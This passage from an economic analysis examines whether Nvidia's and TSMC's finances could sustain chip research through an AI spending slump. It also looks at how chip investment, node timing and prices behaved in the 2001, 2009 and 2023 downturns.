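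AI accounts for a larger share of TSMC's growth than of its sales. HPC contributed about $5.2 billion of the $6.5 billion increase in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. TSMC builds fabs for the sales it expects in later years, so lower expectations for AI growth could reduce its capex even if current AI sales held up.

The capex budget doesn't follow sales from quarter to quarter, though. In October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from a little over 40% to about 44% but didn't change its capex budget (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). TSMC has not yet set a budget for 2027. 张 cites an average analyst forecast of $75 billion, and forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS. The increase from 2026 to 2027 is probably the part of TSMC's investment that depends most on AI.

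### How far Nvidia's revenue could fall

The simplest stress test asks how low revenue can go before gross profit no longer covers operating expenses:

break-even revenue = operating expenses ÷ gross margin

In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's operating expenses were $9.2 billion and its gross margin was 74.8%, so break-even revenue was $12.3 billion. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion. Revenue could therefore have fallen by about 89% before Nvidia had to cut research, borrow or spend savings. A slump would probably also force Nvidia to lower its prices, reducing its margin. At a gross margin of 50%, break-even revenue would be $18.4 billion, and revenue could fall by about 84% before reaching it.

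Even if Nvidia lost all its data center customers, it could still pay for a research program about as large as the one it had a year ago. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, puts revenue from Nvidia's other businesses at about $8.2 billion, mostly from chips for PCs, games, cars and robots. At Nvidia's average margin, that would yield $6.1 billion of gross profit, which is a third less than its current operating expenses but slightly more than the $5.8 billion of operating expenses it had in the same quarter of 2025. This estimate is somewhat generous, because the margin on gaming chips may be lower than the average.

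These calculations count only operating expenses. Nvidia also spends about $2.7 billion a quarter on capex and about $6 billion on its dividend. Including both brings the tolerable fall to 79%. Nvidia's contracts with suppliers matter far more.

### Purchase commitments

Nvidia's purchase commitments oblige it to buy components or pay for factory capacity whether or not it can sell the finished product. These commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 (Nvidia's figure, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha) to $390 billion a year later (secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives the same $390 billion figure and puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The supply commitments equaled about three fiscal quarters of production costs in October 2025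 and now equal thirteen.

Kress said the contracts secured components for "the next several years", which doesn't specify when Nvidia must pay. If Nvidia had to pay the $390 billion evenly over three years, it would owe $32.5 billion a quarter. Adding $9.2 billion of operating expenses brings the total to $41.7 billion, so revenue could fall by only 64% before Nvidia spent more than it took in. If the payments were spread over two years, they would be $48.8 billion a quarter, and revenue could fall by only 50%.

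| What Nvidia has to cover each quarter | Break-even revenue | Fall from $115.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Operating expenses, 74.8% gross margin | $12.3 billion | 89% |
| Operating expenses, 50% gross margin | $18.4 billion | 84% |
| Operating expenses, capex and dividend, 74.8% gross margin | $23.9 billion | 79% |
| Operating expenses and all supply commitments over three years | $41.7 billion | 64% |
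| Operating expenses and all supply commitments over two years | $58.0 billion | 50% |

The last two rows assume that Nvidia needs no components beyond those it has already promised to buy, and that it can neither postpone deliveries nor resell what it doesn't need. Suppliers would probably agree to some delay, because they want Nvidia's business after the slump. Even so, a severe slump could realistically halve Nvidia's revenue, though it is unlikely to cut it by 89%. The commitments therefore mean that a severe slump could put real strain on a company that would otherwise be very safe.

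The same contracts protect chip investment by Nvidia's suppliers. If Nvidia has to pay SK hynix during a slump, SK hynix can spend that money on its own research. Some agreements directly support new capacity. Nvidia announced contracts that will help Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics expand production of substrates, the layered boards under packaged chips. Nvidia therefore carries some of the risk that its suppliers would otherwise face, and the more strictly they enforce the contracts, the more of the loss it bears.

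### Write-downs, debt and customers' finances

In 2025 the US government began to require export licenses for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Companies have to record a loss when they can't sell inventory for what it cost, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 inventory and purchase obligations (Game Industry Library, 2025). The charge was larger than Nvidia's R&D spending that quarter, about $4.0 billion, and it lowered the gross margin to about 60%. R&D spending still rose to $4.3 billion the next quarter.

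That episode shows that Nvidia doesn't cut research after every large loss, but demand for its other chips was booming at the time. A slump would hit all of its products at once. Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory in July 2026, so writing off half of it would cost about $16 billion. Also writing off a quarter of its $390 billion of commitments would cost another $98 billion, more than its record operating profit of $77.5 billion in the October quarter.

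Nvidia borrowed $24.9 billion in the July quarter, raising its long-term debt from $7.5 billion in January to $32.4 billion. It also had $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities, so debt by itself wouldn't force it to cut research. That would cover about two years of R&D at the July quarter's rate, if Nvidia didn't need the money to pay suppliers.

Nvidia has also invested in its own customers. On the August call, Kress said that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI labs, and that she expected labs that rely on its financial support to supply roughly a quarter of its business next year. GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* lists $29 billion of cloud service agreements, plus credit support of up to $105 billion for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. In an AI slump, Nvidia could sell less to a lab, lose money on its shares in that lab and have to honor a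 guarantee on the lab's data center. Kress argued that the risk was limited because other customers could use the same hardware. Her argument is persuasive if one lab fails, but much less so if AI companies in general are cutting back.

### What TSMC could pay for without AI

TSMC's revenue from phones, cars and other products outside HPC was about $15 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $60 billion a year. That is seven or eight times its 2025 R&D spending of NT$246 billion, which is about $8 billion at the exchange rate TSMC uses for its forecasts. However, this revenue is no larger than the 2026 capex budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, and it also has to pay for wages, chemicals and electricity.

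A fuller calculation subtracts TSMC's production costs and operating expenses. In 2025, production costs, excluding depreciation (the yearly charge for machines it has already bought), were about 22% of revenue. On $60 billion of sales, that leaves about $47 billion. Operating expenses, including R&D, now run at almost $15 billion a year, so TSMC would have about $32 billion before tax for capital spending. That is half of its 2026 capital budget, but slightly more than the NT$956 billion (about $30 billion) it spent in 2024.

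Losing all HPC revenue is an extreme case because it would also mean nobody bought laptop or ordinary server chips. If AI supplies 40% of TSMC's revenue, losing only AI revenue would leave annual sales of about $112 billion and, under the same cost assumptions, about $72 billion for capex, taxes and dividends. If AI supplies 25%, TSMC would have about $94 billion for those uses.

These figures make TSMC's position look somewhat better than it would be. A half-empty fab still needs most of its staff and much of its electricity, so costs would fall proportionally less than sales. Phone companies would also bargain for lower prices once TSMC had spare capacity. On the other hand, TSMC had $126 billion of cash and securities in September 2026, enough for about two years of capex at the 2026 rate or sixteen years of R&D at the 2025 rate. Its bonds and bank loans totaled about $32 billion at the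 end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, its cash from operations was more than twice its capex.

TSMC could afford most of its present investment without AI customers, but it wouldn't want to make it, because it would have no use for its new N3 fabs. It would still have reason to fund research on A14 and later nodes, since phone and PC companies will want those nodes too, and TSMC can pay for the research with a small part of what they spend. It is less clear whether they would buy enough chips to justify building the fabs for a whole new node.

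### Pressure from shareholders

A company that can afford its R&D may still cut it to raise short-term profit. R&D spending lowers reported profit immediately, while accounting rules spread the cost of a factory over years of depreciation. Cutting a dollar of R&D therefore raises next quarter's profit more than cutting a dollar of capital spending.

Nvidia's shareholders would gain little from a research cut unless the slump were very deep. If R&D makes up the same share of operating expenses as in July, it now costs about $7.7 billion a quarter, and cutting it by a fifth would save $1.5 billion. If revenue fell by half and margins stayed the same, operating profit would be about $34 billion, and the cut would raise it by less than 5%. If revenue fell by 80%, operating profit would be only $8 billion, and the cut would raise it by almost a fifth.

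Nvidia could first stop buying back its shares. In the October quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends, about three times its total operating expenses. Nvidia plans to return at least half of its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) to shareholders, but it has no obligation to buy any particular number of shares. TSMC has less flexibility because it relies on dividends rather than buybacks and has promised shareholders steady increases. It paid NT$156 billion (about $5 billion) in dividends in the third quarter, more than its total operating expenses.

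Falling share prices can also raise the cost of research. Stock-based pay cost Nvidia $2.0 billion in the July quarter, compared with total operating expenses of $8.4 billion. If the shares lose half their value, engineers will want more shares or more cash, and competitors may try to hire them. Nvidia could then lose researchers even if it doesn't cut its research budget.

### Other payers

Phones are TSMC's largest market after HPC, accounting for 21% of revenue. That is about $39 billion a year, or about five times what TSMC spent on R&D in 2025. Phone makers also want the most advanced chips, because chips that use less power extend battery life. TSMC plans to more than double its annual N2 capacity in 2027, and Wei attributes the demand to smartphones as well as to HPC and AI.

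An AI slump might even help these customers. Wei said that higher component prices were holding back consumer electronics and other price-sensitive markets, and AI demand is a big reason memory is expensive. If AI companies bought less memory, phones and PCs would get cheaper and their makers might sell more of them. That would offset some of TSMC's losses, but it would hardly help the memory makers, which would be selling at lower prices.

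Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also pay for AI chip research by designing their own accelerators. They can fund this work from advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud services, so their design teams depend less on AI revenue than an AI chip startup's does. But these companies are the largest AI buyers. Kress cited forecasts that the top five would spend nearly $800 billion on capex in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. If they lost confidence in AI, they might cut both chip purchases and chip design, or they might keep designing chips to avoid paying Nvidia's margin. Their research is probably safer in a slump than their purchases, but it still depends partly on AI spending.

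Some AI spending comes from investors rather than from sales. Kress said venture capital funding for AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026, and that roughly 70% of it goes on computing. That money could disappear faster than Google's advertising income, because a startup that fails to raise its next round has no other money to spend on computing.

Governments subsidize chip factories mainly because they want chips made at home, so they have reason to continue during an AI slump. In 2025, TSMC received NT$76.3 billion (about $2.4 billion) in government grants for property and equipment, equal to 6% of what it spent on them that year.

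The larger government programs are also small compared with private capex. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives over several years, less than two thirds of TSMC's capex budget for 2026 alone. A separate US tax credit, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% of qualifying investment in 2025, could be worth more, but companies get it only if they build, so it shrinks when they cancel fabs in a slump. South Korea also relies mainly on tax credits, and in 2025 it raised the rate for large chipmakers from 15% to 20%.

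The European Chips Act of 2023 aims to mobilize €43 billion of public and private money, much of it for factories well behind the leading edge. Japan has offered about ¥1.2 trillion toward TSMC's two fabs in Kumamoto and has put well over ¥1 trillion into Rapidus, a new company developing a 2-nanometer process. The Rapidus money funds leading-edge research that doesn't depend on current AI sales, although the company will eventually need customers.

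China's support depends least on AI revenue, because it is meant to replace foreign technology. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has capital of 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion. But export controls keep Chinese foundries from buying EUV machines, so much of this money goes toward catching up with processes that TSMC already has. The fund could keep Chinese chips improving through an AI slump without advancing the world's best chip technology.

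## What happened to chip progress in the downturns of 2001 and 2009

A chipmaker that can afford to keep investing through a slump may still choose not to. Chip sales fell sharply in 2001 and again in 2008 and 2009, before AI companies were important customers. In those downturns, the leading firms mostly protected research spending and cut spending on factories, and most new nodes arrived close to schedule.

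### The 2001 downturn

In the late 1990s, telephone companies built networks for traffic that did not yet exist, and internet start-ups bought servers with their investors' money. When many start-ups failed and the telephone companies stopped building, chip orders collapsed and customers used up their stock. In September 2002, Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, was still blaming the slump on telecom overinvestment and dot-com bankruptcies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech Recovery Slow in Coming, Intel CEO Says*.

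World chip sales reached a record $204 billion in 2000. In May 2001 the industry's statistics organization forecast $177 billion for the year, and in October it lowered the forecast to about $139 billion (The Register, 2001). The final count was also $139 billion, down 32% from 2000 (Vision Systems Design, *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market*). Sales stopped falling in the fourth quarter, after three quarters of double-digit declines.

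Spending on chipmaking machines fell even more. Equipment sales dropped 41% in 2001, according to Electronics Online's *Chip equipment sales fall*. In Taiwan, where the largest foundries are, sales dropped 65%, from $9.3 billion to $3.2 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest.

Intel was then the largest chipmaker and the leader in manufacturing technology. Its revenue fell by a fifth in 2001, but it spent more on factories than the year before, as its *Financial summary* shows. It cut factory spending in 2002.

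| Year | Intel's revenue | R&D | Capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $33.7 billion | $3.9 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 2001 | $26.5 billion | $3.8 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2002 | $26.8 billion | $4.0 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 2003 | $30.1 billion | $4.4 billion | $3.7 billion |

Barrett had announced the policy in March 2001, when he promised to spend about $12 billion on capex and R&D that year. "You never save your way out of a recession," he told developers, according to Waters (2001) in *Intel's Barrett*. Intel ended up spending $11.1 billion. The industry already had too many factories. In the shareholder letter of its *2001 Annual Report*, Intel justified building more by arguing that spare capacity is usually for old technology and that the chips that end a downturn need new technology.

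Intel also expected to gain on its rivals. Motorola and others were planning to give up manufacturing and rely on foundries, and Intel hoped to get a full generation ahead of them, according to Fortune's *Intel's $10 billion gamble*. That motive is fairly dependable, because a competitor's weakness makes investment more attractive during a slump. But few companies could have afforded to act on it. Intel's operations brought in $8.7 billion of cash in 2001, and the company held $11.6 billion in cash and short-term investments against $1.5 billion of debt.

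The 3% fall in Intel's R&D came mainly from savings on things like travel. But Intel also canceled research outside its main business. It bought Xircom, a maker of networking cards, in March 2001, and by autumn it had dropped nine of Xircom's 20 unfinished projects to concentrate on its core products. The businesses Intel bought also added to its R&D total, so spending in the rest of the company probably fell by more than 3%.

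By January 2002 the recovery still hadn't come, and Intel planned to cut capex to $5.5 billion that year and raise R&D to $4.1 billion. It spent $4.7 billion on capex and $4.0 billion on R&D, according to its *2002 Annual Report*. Even the company best known for investing through a downturn cut its factory spending by more than a third once the downturn had lasted a year, though it never made a comparable cut to research.

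### Node timing after 2001

Intel's 130-nanometer (nm) process went into production months ahead of schedule in 2001, and four factories were using it by the end of the year. It made the Pentium 4 processor almost 30% smaller. The next node, 90 nm, took longer. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, lists when Intel introduced its first processor at each node:

| Node | First Intel processor | Years since previous node |
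|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | Q2 1999 | 1.75 |
| 130 nm | Q1 2001 | 1.75 |
| 90 nm | Q1 2004 | 3 |
| 65 nm | Q1 2006 | 2 |
| 45 nm | Q4 2007 | 1.75 |
| 32 nm | Q1 2010 | 2.25 |
| 22 nm | Q2 2012 | 2.25 |
| 14 nm | Q3 2014 | 2.25 |

The three-year wait for 90 nm is the longest in the table. It began in the year of the slump, but other causes explain it better. Part of the gap is due to 130 nm arriving early. Intel had planned its first 90 nm processor for the second half of 2003, so the processor was a few months late, and engineers were struggling at the time with transistors that leaked current and ran hot. Intel's research budget also rose in 2002 and 2003, so a shortage of research money is an unlikely cause, although the lower capex may have slowed the spread of 90 nm to more factories.

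### The slow move to larger wafers

The switch from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers is a better example of a delay that weak demand made worse. A chipmaker processes a whole wafer at once, so a larger wafer yields more chips per pass through the machines. Intel estimated that a 300 mm wafer would provide 2.4 times as many chips and cut the manufacturing cost of each chip by 30%. This saving raises chip area per dollar and leaves transistor density unchanged.

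In the mid-1990s, chipmakers and equipment companies aimed to start production on 300 mm wafers around 1998. Equipment companies developed the new machines largely at their own expense. Then chip sales fell in 1998, chipmakers postponed their orders, and the first volume production came only in 2001, just as sales collapsed. Intel began its conversion that year and planned to increase production in 2002, but it also stopped work for about a year on a large new fab in Ireland. Foundries in Taiwan slowed their own 300 mm fabs. The equipment companies waited years to earn back their money, and this made them wary of the next step, 450 mm wafers, which never reached production.

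Most of the delay came before 2001, so the dot-com collapse can't account for all of it. The 2001 slump mainly slowed the spread of 300 mm fabs. Such a delay raises a company's costs substantially, but only until it finishes converting. If half of its production is on each wafer size and the larger size cuts the cost per chip by 30%, average cost is 85% of the old level instead of 70%, so chips cost about a fifth more than they would after full conversion.

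Intel did eventually get the saving from the new wafers. Its cost per transistor fell 68% in the move from 130 nm on the old wafers to 90 nm on the new ones, according to figures it showed investors in 2012, which Flamm reproduces. In the other moves between process generations from 1995 to 2012, the cost fell by 34% to 51%.

### Prices in 2001

Buyers benefited from the slump. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) estimates yearly changes in the price of microprocessors of a given performance. Its results imply that this price fell by about 62% between 2000 and 2001, then by a little more than a quarter in each of the next two years.

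Lower profit margins explain part of the 2001 price fall. Intel's gross margin dropped from 62% to 49%, so the ratio of its revenue to its production costs fell by 26%, from 2.67 to 1.97. If that ratio also applied to its microprocessors, the thinner margin alone would have cut prices by 26%. To reach the total fall of 62%, the cost of a given amount of performance must have fallen by about 49%, since 0.74 × 0.51 is 0.38. This split is rough, because Intel's production costs included idle machines and the expense of starting up the new process, but it shows how much a slump can exaggerate the speed of technical progress. Intel's gross margin had recovered to about 58% by 2004, so prices fell more slowly than costs in the years between.

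### The 2008–09 downturn

The financial crisis of 2008 made companies and households postpone buying computers, phones and cars. Chip sales in December 2008 were 22% lower than a year earlier, but the fall came so late that sales for the whole year were only 2.8% lower, at $248.6 billion, according to Space Daily's *First drop in semiconductor sales since 2001* (2009). In the first quarter of 2009, sales were about 30% lower than a year earlier. They fell another 9% in 2009 as a whole, to $226 billion, then rose by almost a third in 2010, to a record $298 billion.

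Chipmakers again cut equipment spending first. World sales of chipmaking machines fell from $42.8 billion in 2007 to $29.5 billion in 2008 and $15.9 billion in 2009. ASML's revenue fell 46% in 2009, to about €1.6 billion, and the company made a loss. Yet it cut R&D by only about 10% and kept developing its EUV machines, even though R&D was taking up almost 30% of its revenue.

Intel's managers treated the slump as routine. "We're sort of genetically set up to handle it," said Sean Maloney, the head of sales and marketing, in *Intel's plan to ride out the recession* (Fortt, 2008). In January 2009 Intel announced that it would close several older plants. In February it committed $7 billion over two years to factories in Oregon, Arizona and New Mexico that would use its new 32 nm process. It also sped up its move to that process by dropping some processors planned for 45 nm and going straight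 to 32 nm versions.

Despite the announcement, Intel's capex fell from $5.2 billion to $4.5 billion in 2009, while its R&D spending stayed at about $5.7 billion and its revenue fell 7%, to $35.1 billion. Intel would have needed to spend much of the $7 billion anyway to move to the next node.

TSMC reversed a planned spending cut during the 2009 slump. Its revenue in the first quarter was 55% lower than a year earlier, and it planned to cut capex by about 20%, to $1.5 billion. In June its founder, Morris Chang, returned as chief executive. TSMC raised the budget to $2.3 billion in July and $2.7 billion in October, well above what it had spent in 2008, and in 2010 it spent $5.9 billion. Orders were already recovering when Chang returned, but he expanded much faster than the recovery at that point required, and TSMC then had capacity for the smartphone chips that came next. The episode also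 shows that capex can depend heavily on who runs a company, since two chief executives chose very different budgets for the same business within six months.

### Node timing and the 40 nm trouble

Intel introduced its first 32 nm processors in early 2010, nine quarters after its first 45 nm processors, and its first 22 nm processors followed nine quarters later. This pace was slightly slower than Intel's best, but there was no sign of a gap around the 2009 downturn.

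TSMC had more trouble. It started volume production at 40 nm in November 2008, but during 2009 the share of working chips on each wafer was reportedly as low as 40% at times. One cause was that supposedly identical processing chambers gave different results. That kind of problem appears when a foundry adds machines to raise output, so it's hard to blame on the earlier budget cut. AMD and Nvidia used the 40 nm process for their newest graphics chips, and some of those chips were scarce until TSMC brought the problem under control in early 2010, more than a year after volume production began.

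The next node, 28 nm, was late. In September 2008 TSMC said that initial production would begin in early 2010, but volume production started only in October 2011. Initial production normally comes some quarters before volume production, so the delay was less than the year and a half between those dates. Transistors at 28 nm also needed materials that TSMC had not used before. The slump may have contributed to the delay, but the 40 nm problem and the new materials would probably have delayed 28 nm without it.

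### The failure of Qimonda

The slump was worst for memory makers. They had built too many factories in the boom years, and memory prices had been collapsing since 2007. Qimonda, a German company, was the last European maker of DRAM (the main working memory in computers) and made about a tenth of the world's supply. It filed for insolvency in January 2009, after the collapse of a rescue package of about €325 million from the state of Saxony, Qimonda's parent company Infineon and a Portuguese bank.

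Qimonda had been developing a memory cell with some of its control lines buried below the silicon surface, which saves space and power. Its rivals later used buried lines too, and the Chinese company CXMT built its first memory products partly on Qimonda's technical documents. Qimonda's failure therefore ended its research program, but the knowledge its researchers had gained survived, and the remaining companies continued development.

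But the failure also reduced competition. Flamm reports that by 2011 three companies, Samsung, Hynix and Micron, had 80% to 90% of world DRAM sales. He also reports that export prices for Korean DRAM fell 38% a year from early 2005 to late 2011, then rose about 2% a year over the next five years. He attributes much of this change to technical limits on shrinking memory. The timing also fits a market with fewer sellers, and price data alone can't separate the two causes. A slump could slow later price declines by reducing competition, even if it never slowed research.

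### Prices in 2009

Microprocessor prices again fell quickly. Estimates by Byrne and colleagues imply that they fell about 56% between 2008 and 2009, compared with 51% the year before and 35% the year after. These yearly figures have wide margins of error, so the 2009 fall may not have been unusual.

Foundry prices, by contrast, fell more slowly in the slump year of 2009 than the year before. Flamm cites a study by Byrne, Kovak and Michaels that found the quality-adjusted price of a finished wafer fell 12% in 2008 and 8.5% in 2009. Foundries may have left machines idle instead of cutting prices further.

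### The dispute over microprocessor prices

The official US producer price index for microprocessors fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, 26% a year from 2004 to 2009, and only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. If these figures were right, chip progress nearly stopped within a decade of the dot-com collapse, and a delayed effect of the slump would be one possible reason.

Estimates of chip progress in the two downturns depend on how statisticians compare chips of different quality. A matched-model index follows the price of the same chip from one date to the next. This works well if sellers cut the price of old chips when better ones appear. But if a $300 chip stays at $300 when a new chip, twice as fast, goes on sale for the same price, the index shows no change, even though buyers can now get twice the speed per dollar.

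Byrne and colleagues argue that this is what happened at Intel. Intel cut the price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within four quarters of its release. It did the same for about 60% of the chips it introduced from 2004 to 2009, and for about 20% of later ones. Intel may have stopped discounting old chips, or it may have kept giving large customers discounts that it no longer published. In either case, the official index, which appears to rely on Intel's posted prices, would miss much of the improvement.

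A hedonic index tries to avoid this problem by estimating how price depends on quality. For each pair of neighboring years, Byrne and colleagues fit an equation of this form:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 if the chip's price is from the later year, otherwise 0)

Prices for chips of equal performance fell by about 62% between 2000 and 2001. The number *d*, which measures this change on a log scale, was −0.98, so prices in 2001 were e^(−0.98), or about 38%, of their 2000 level. Performance is measured by scores from SPEC, a non-profit organization that times processors on standard programs. The preferred estimates use only prices from early in a chip's life, because those are more likely to be what customers paid.

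They also ran the equation with technical characteristics, such as clock speed (the number of processing cycles per second) and memory on the chip, in place of SPEC scores. The two versions agree until 2004 and then separate:

| Average yearly change in microprocessor prices | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official producer price index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Byrne and colleagues, using performance | −42% | −46% | −42% |
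| Byrne and colleagues, using technical characteristics | −41% | −18% | −14% |

Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, favors adjusting prices for chips' technical characteristics. He collected Intel's price lists from 1996 to 2014 and compared each list with the next, controlling for clock speed, number of cores, memory, power use and other features. In his preferred index, prices fell 50% a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004 and 10% a year over the following 21 months. They then fell 35% a year until January 2009, 13% a year until late 2010, and 3.5% a year after that.

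He objects that a chip's price depends on more than its performance. Some features make a chip more expensive to produce, and leaving them out of an equation can make their effect look like a change over time. To show this, he simulated a market in which prices for identical chips fell by $10. An equation that included the relevant features correctly estimated the $10 fall, while one that included only speed estimated a fall of $75.

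The simulation shows that the error can be large, but Flamm chose the numbers in it, so it doesn't show how large the error was for real chips. His own method also has a weakness in the years in dispute. Clock speeds stopped rising around 2004, but Intel kept making processors faster by improving their design and adding cores. Byrne and colleagues found that their characteristics version implied no improvement in chip quality from 2010 to 2013, which is hard to believe because SPEC scores kept rising.

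A simpler calculation avoids both equations. Byrne and colleagues report that the average posted price of a newly introduced desktop chip fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, while SPEC performance grew 41% a year until 2004 and 29% a year afterwards. Price-performance therefore grew about 58% a year before 2004 (1.41 ÷ 0.89) and 45% a year after it (1.29 ÷ 0.89). Flamm's lower estimates of performance growth after 2005, between 17% and 25% a year, would reduce the later figure to between 31% and 40%. The calculation relies on posted prices and assumes they fell at the same rate in both periods, but it suggests that progress did slow, though much less than the official index implied.

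It also gives slower progress than the performance-based hedonic index, in which prices fell 42% a year, so a dollar bought 72% more each year. This is because buyers paid a large premium for the fastest chips. Between 2007 and 2012, a chip with 10% more performance sold for about 28% more, so the hedonic index counts a 10% gain as worth 28%. A measure like FLOP/s per dollar counts it as 10%, which is more useful to someone who can buy two slower chips instead of one fast one.

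### Physics, competition or demand

Microprocessor performance grew about 50% a year from 1990 to 2000 and 23% a year from 2001 to 2008, according to Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*. He uses performance instead of price because demand and competition can change prices even when technology stays the same. In his model, long-run progress depends on how quickly equipment companies produce machines that can make smaller transistors, and on how well chip designers turn extra transistors into speed. He concludes that the equipment companies kept up their faster pace after 2000 but the designers fell behind.

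Heat was the main reason. Until about 2004, each smaller transistor used proportionally less power, so designers could put more of them on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. When that stopped, Intel had to use its extra transistors for more cores. Extra cores help only if software can divide its work among them, which many programs can't do well. Transistor density kept rising, but each transistor contributed less to performance.

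Data on nodes support this account. Byrne and colleagues calculate that Intel took an average of 1.9 years to shrink the width of its smallest features by 30%, both from 1994 to 2004 and from 2004 to 2014. Their earlier paper, *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013), also concluded that semiconductor technology kept advancing after 2004.

By Flamm's estimates, performance growth fell from about 60% a year in the late 1990s to about 33% a year from the end of 2000 to 2004, though clock speeds were still rising for most of that time. Heat can't fully explain the early part of the slowdown, which began at almost the same time as the slump. Design choices explain some of the slowdown, because the Pentium 4 of late 2000 did less work in each clock cycle than the processor it replaced. If the slump had been the main cause, performance growth should have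 recovered when sales did, but it slowed further after chip sales passed their old record in 2004.

Competition affected prices more than it affected technology. *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2002) found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially during the 1990s, so the decade's record price declines came partly from falling profit margins, which couldn't keep falling forever. In 2006 Intel introduced a strong new design, and within months its main rival, AMD, no longer had any chips in the expensive part of the market. With less competition, Intel had less reason to cut the prices of older chips, which may help explain both its flatter posted prices and the slow decline in the official index.

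A clearer slowdown came later. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, used SPEC scores and release prices to measure the cost of computation, which fell rapidly until about 2015 and more slowly since. Grace (2017) had tentatively found a sharper slowdown, with the time it took computing to become ten times cheaper rising from about four years to about twelve. Flamm dates the end of Intel's two-year rhythm to 2014. None of these dates is close to a slump, and world chip sales were growing in most of those years, which suggests that technical difficulty and rising costs slowed progress while demand was healthy.

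### Why a longer slump could do more damage

Both downturns were short. Chip sales fell for less than a year in 2001, stayed roughly flat in 2002 and rose 18% in 2003. In 2009 they were recovering by spring. A company can keep its engineers for a year or two in the hope of a recovery, but it would find that harder to justify after five years. Intel made a large cut to its capital spending in its second year of weak sales, which suggests that even companies determined to keep investing cut back if weak sales persist.

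Laptops, mobile phones and digital cameras also replaced the demand lost in the dot-com collapse, and smartphones did the same after 2009. Flash memory, which phones and cameras use for storage, became the first product to use new memory nodes in the 2000s, ahead of DRAM. If AI spending collapsed, the industry would need another market of similar size, which might not appear.

The industry also had more companies at the leading edge in 2001. If Intel had cut its research, IBM, AMD, TSMC and several Japanese and Korean firms would have continued theirs. By 2019, according to Flamm, only Samsung, Intel and TSMC were still developing the most advanced processes for logic chips. A bad decision at one company therefore affects chip progress more now than it would have in 2001.

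Shrinking transistors was also easier then. Engineers knew roughly how to reach the next few nodes, and each one made transistors much cheaper, so a company that skipped a node would have lost customers quickly. Waiting a year is less risky when a new node costs more and brings smaller improvements.

Finally, the downturns are good evidence of how firms behave when sales fall, but much weaker evidence of how chips would improve if research collapsed, because the leading companies didn't let that happen in either downturn.

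### Research, capacity and node timing

Research spending fell much less than revenue at Intel in 2001 and at ASML in 2009. For each 1% fall in revenue, Intel's R&D fell about 0.12% and ASML's fell about 0.2%. In the opening section's hypothetical AI slump, we assumed that research would fall 0.5% for each 1%. If it fell only 0.2%, the same 30% fall in revenue would reduce research by 6%, and a yearly improvement of 20% would become one of 19.4%.

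These ratios leave out the growth in R&D spending that companies gave up. Intel's R&D spending grew about 22% a year from 1992 to 2000, then barely changed for two years. Todd worried about this kind of plateau, yet progress at Intel did not come close to stopping. Two years is a short test, though, and some of the work for the next nodes was already complete.

Spending on chip-making equipment fell more than chip sales in both downturns. In 2001 equipment sales fell 1.3% for each 1% fall in chip sales. From 2007 to 2009 they fell 63%, more than five times the roughly 11% fall in chip sales, then more than doubled in 2010. A slump in AI spending would therefore probably cause a large, quick fall in factory building. The main harm would probably be fewer chips and smaller cost savings from new factories, such as those that came with 300 mm wafers.

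The downturns had little effect on node timing, even years later. A node takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high volume, so any harm from the 2001 slump should have appeared mainly between 2006 and 2008. In those years, Intel introduced 65 nm two years after its previous node, and 45 nm less than two years after that. Harm from the 2009 slump should have appeared around 2014 to 2016. Intel did start to miss its schedule then, and its 10 nm processors didn't arrive until 2019. But Intel had doubled its R&D spending between 2009 and 2014, so a lack of research money is a poor explanation for that delay.

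## What happened in the downturn of 2023

When demand fell in late 2022, chipmakers cut factory spending but mostly protected research, as they had in 2001 and 2009. But this time, one memory maker also delayed a new generation of chips because it expected demand to grow more slowly.

### The glut after the pandemic

During the pandemic people bought more PCs and other electronics, and manufacturers who feared shortages stockpiled chips. Demand then dropped in 2022. In Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2022 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra blamed inflation, the war in Ukraine and lockdowns in China, and said customers were also using up their stockpiles.

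When chip buyers use up their stocks, their orders fall much more than final sales. Suppose a PC maker uses 100 memory chips a month and cuts its stock from three months' supply to two. Over the next two months it uses 200 chips but buys only 100, so its orders halve even though it makes as many PCs as before.

The unsold chips then piled up at the memory makers. SK hynix's inventory grew 75% in 2022, to 15.7 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Inventory Assets Reach 15 Trillion Won*. Micron's inventory rose from 139 days' worth at the start of September 2022 to 214 days' worth three months later. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022), Mehrotra said the industry's imbalance between supply and demand was the worst in 13 years.

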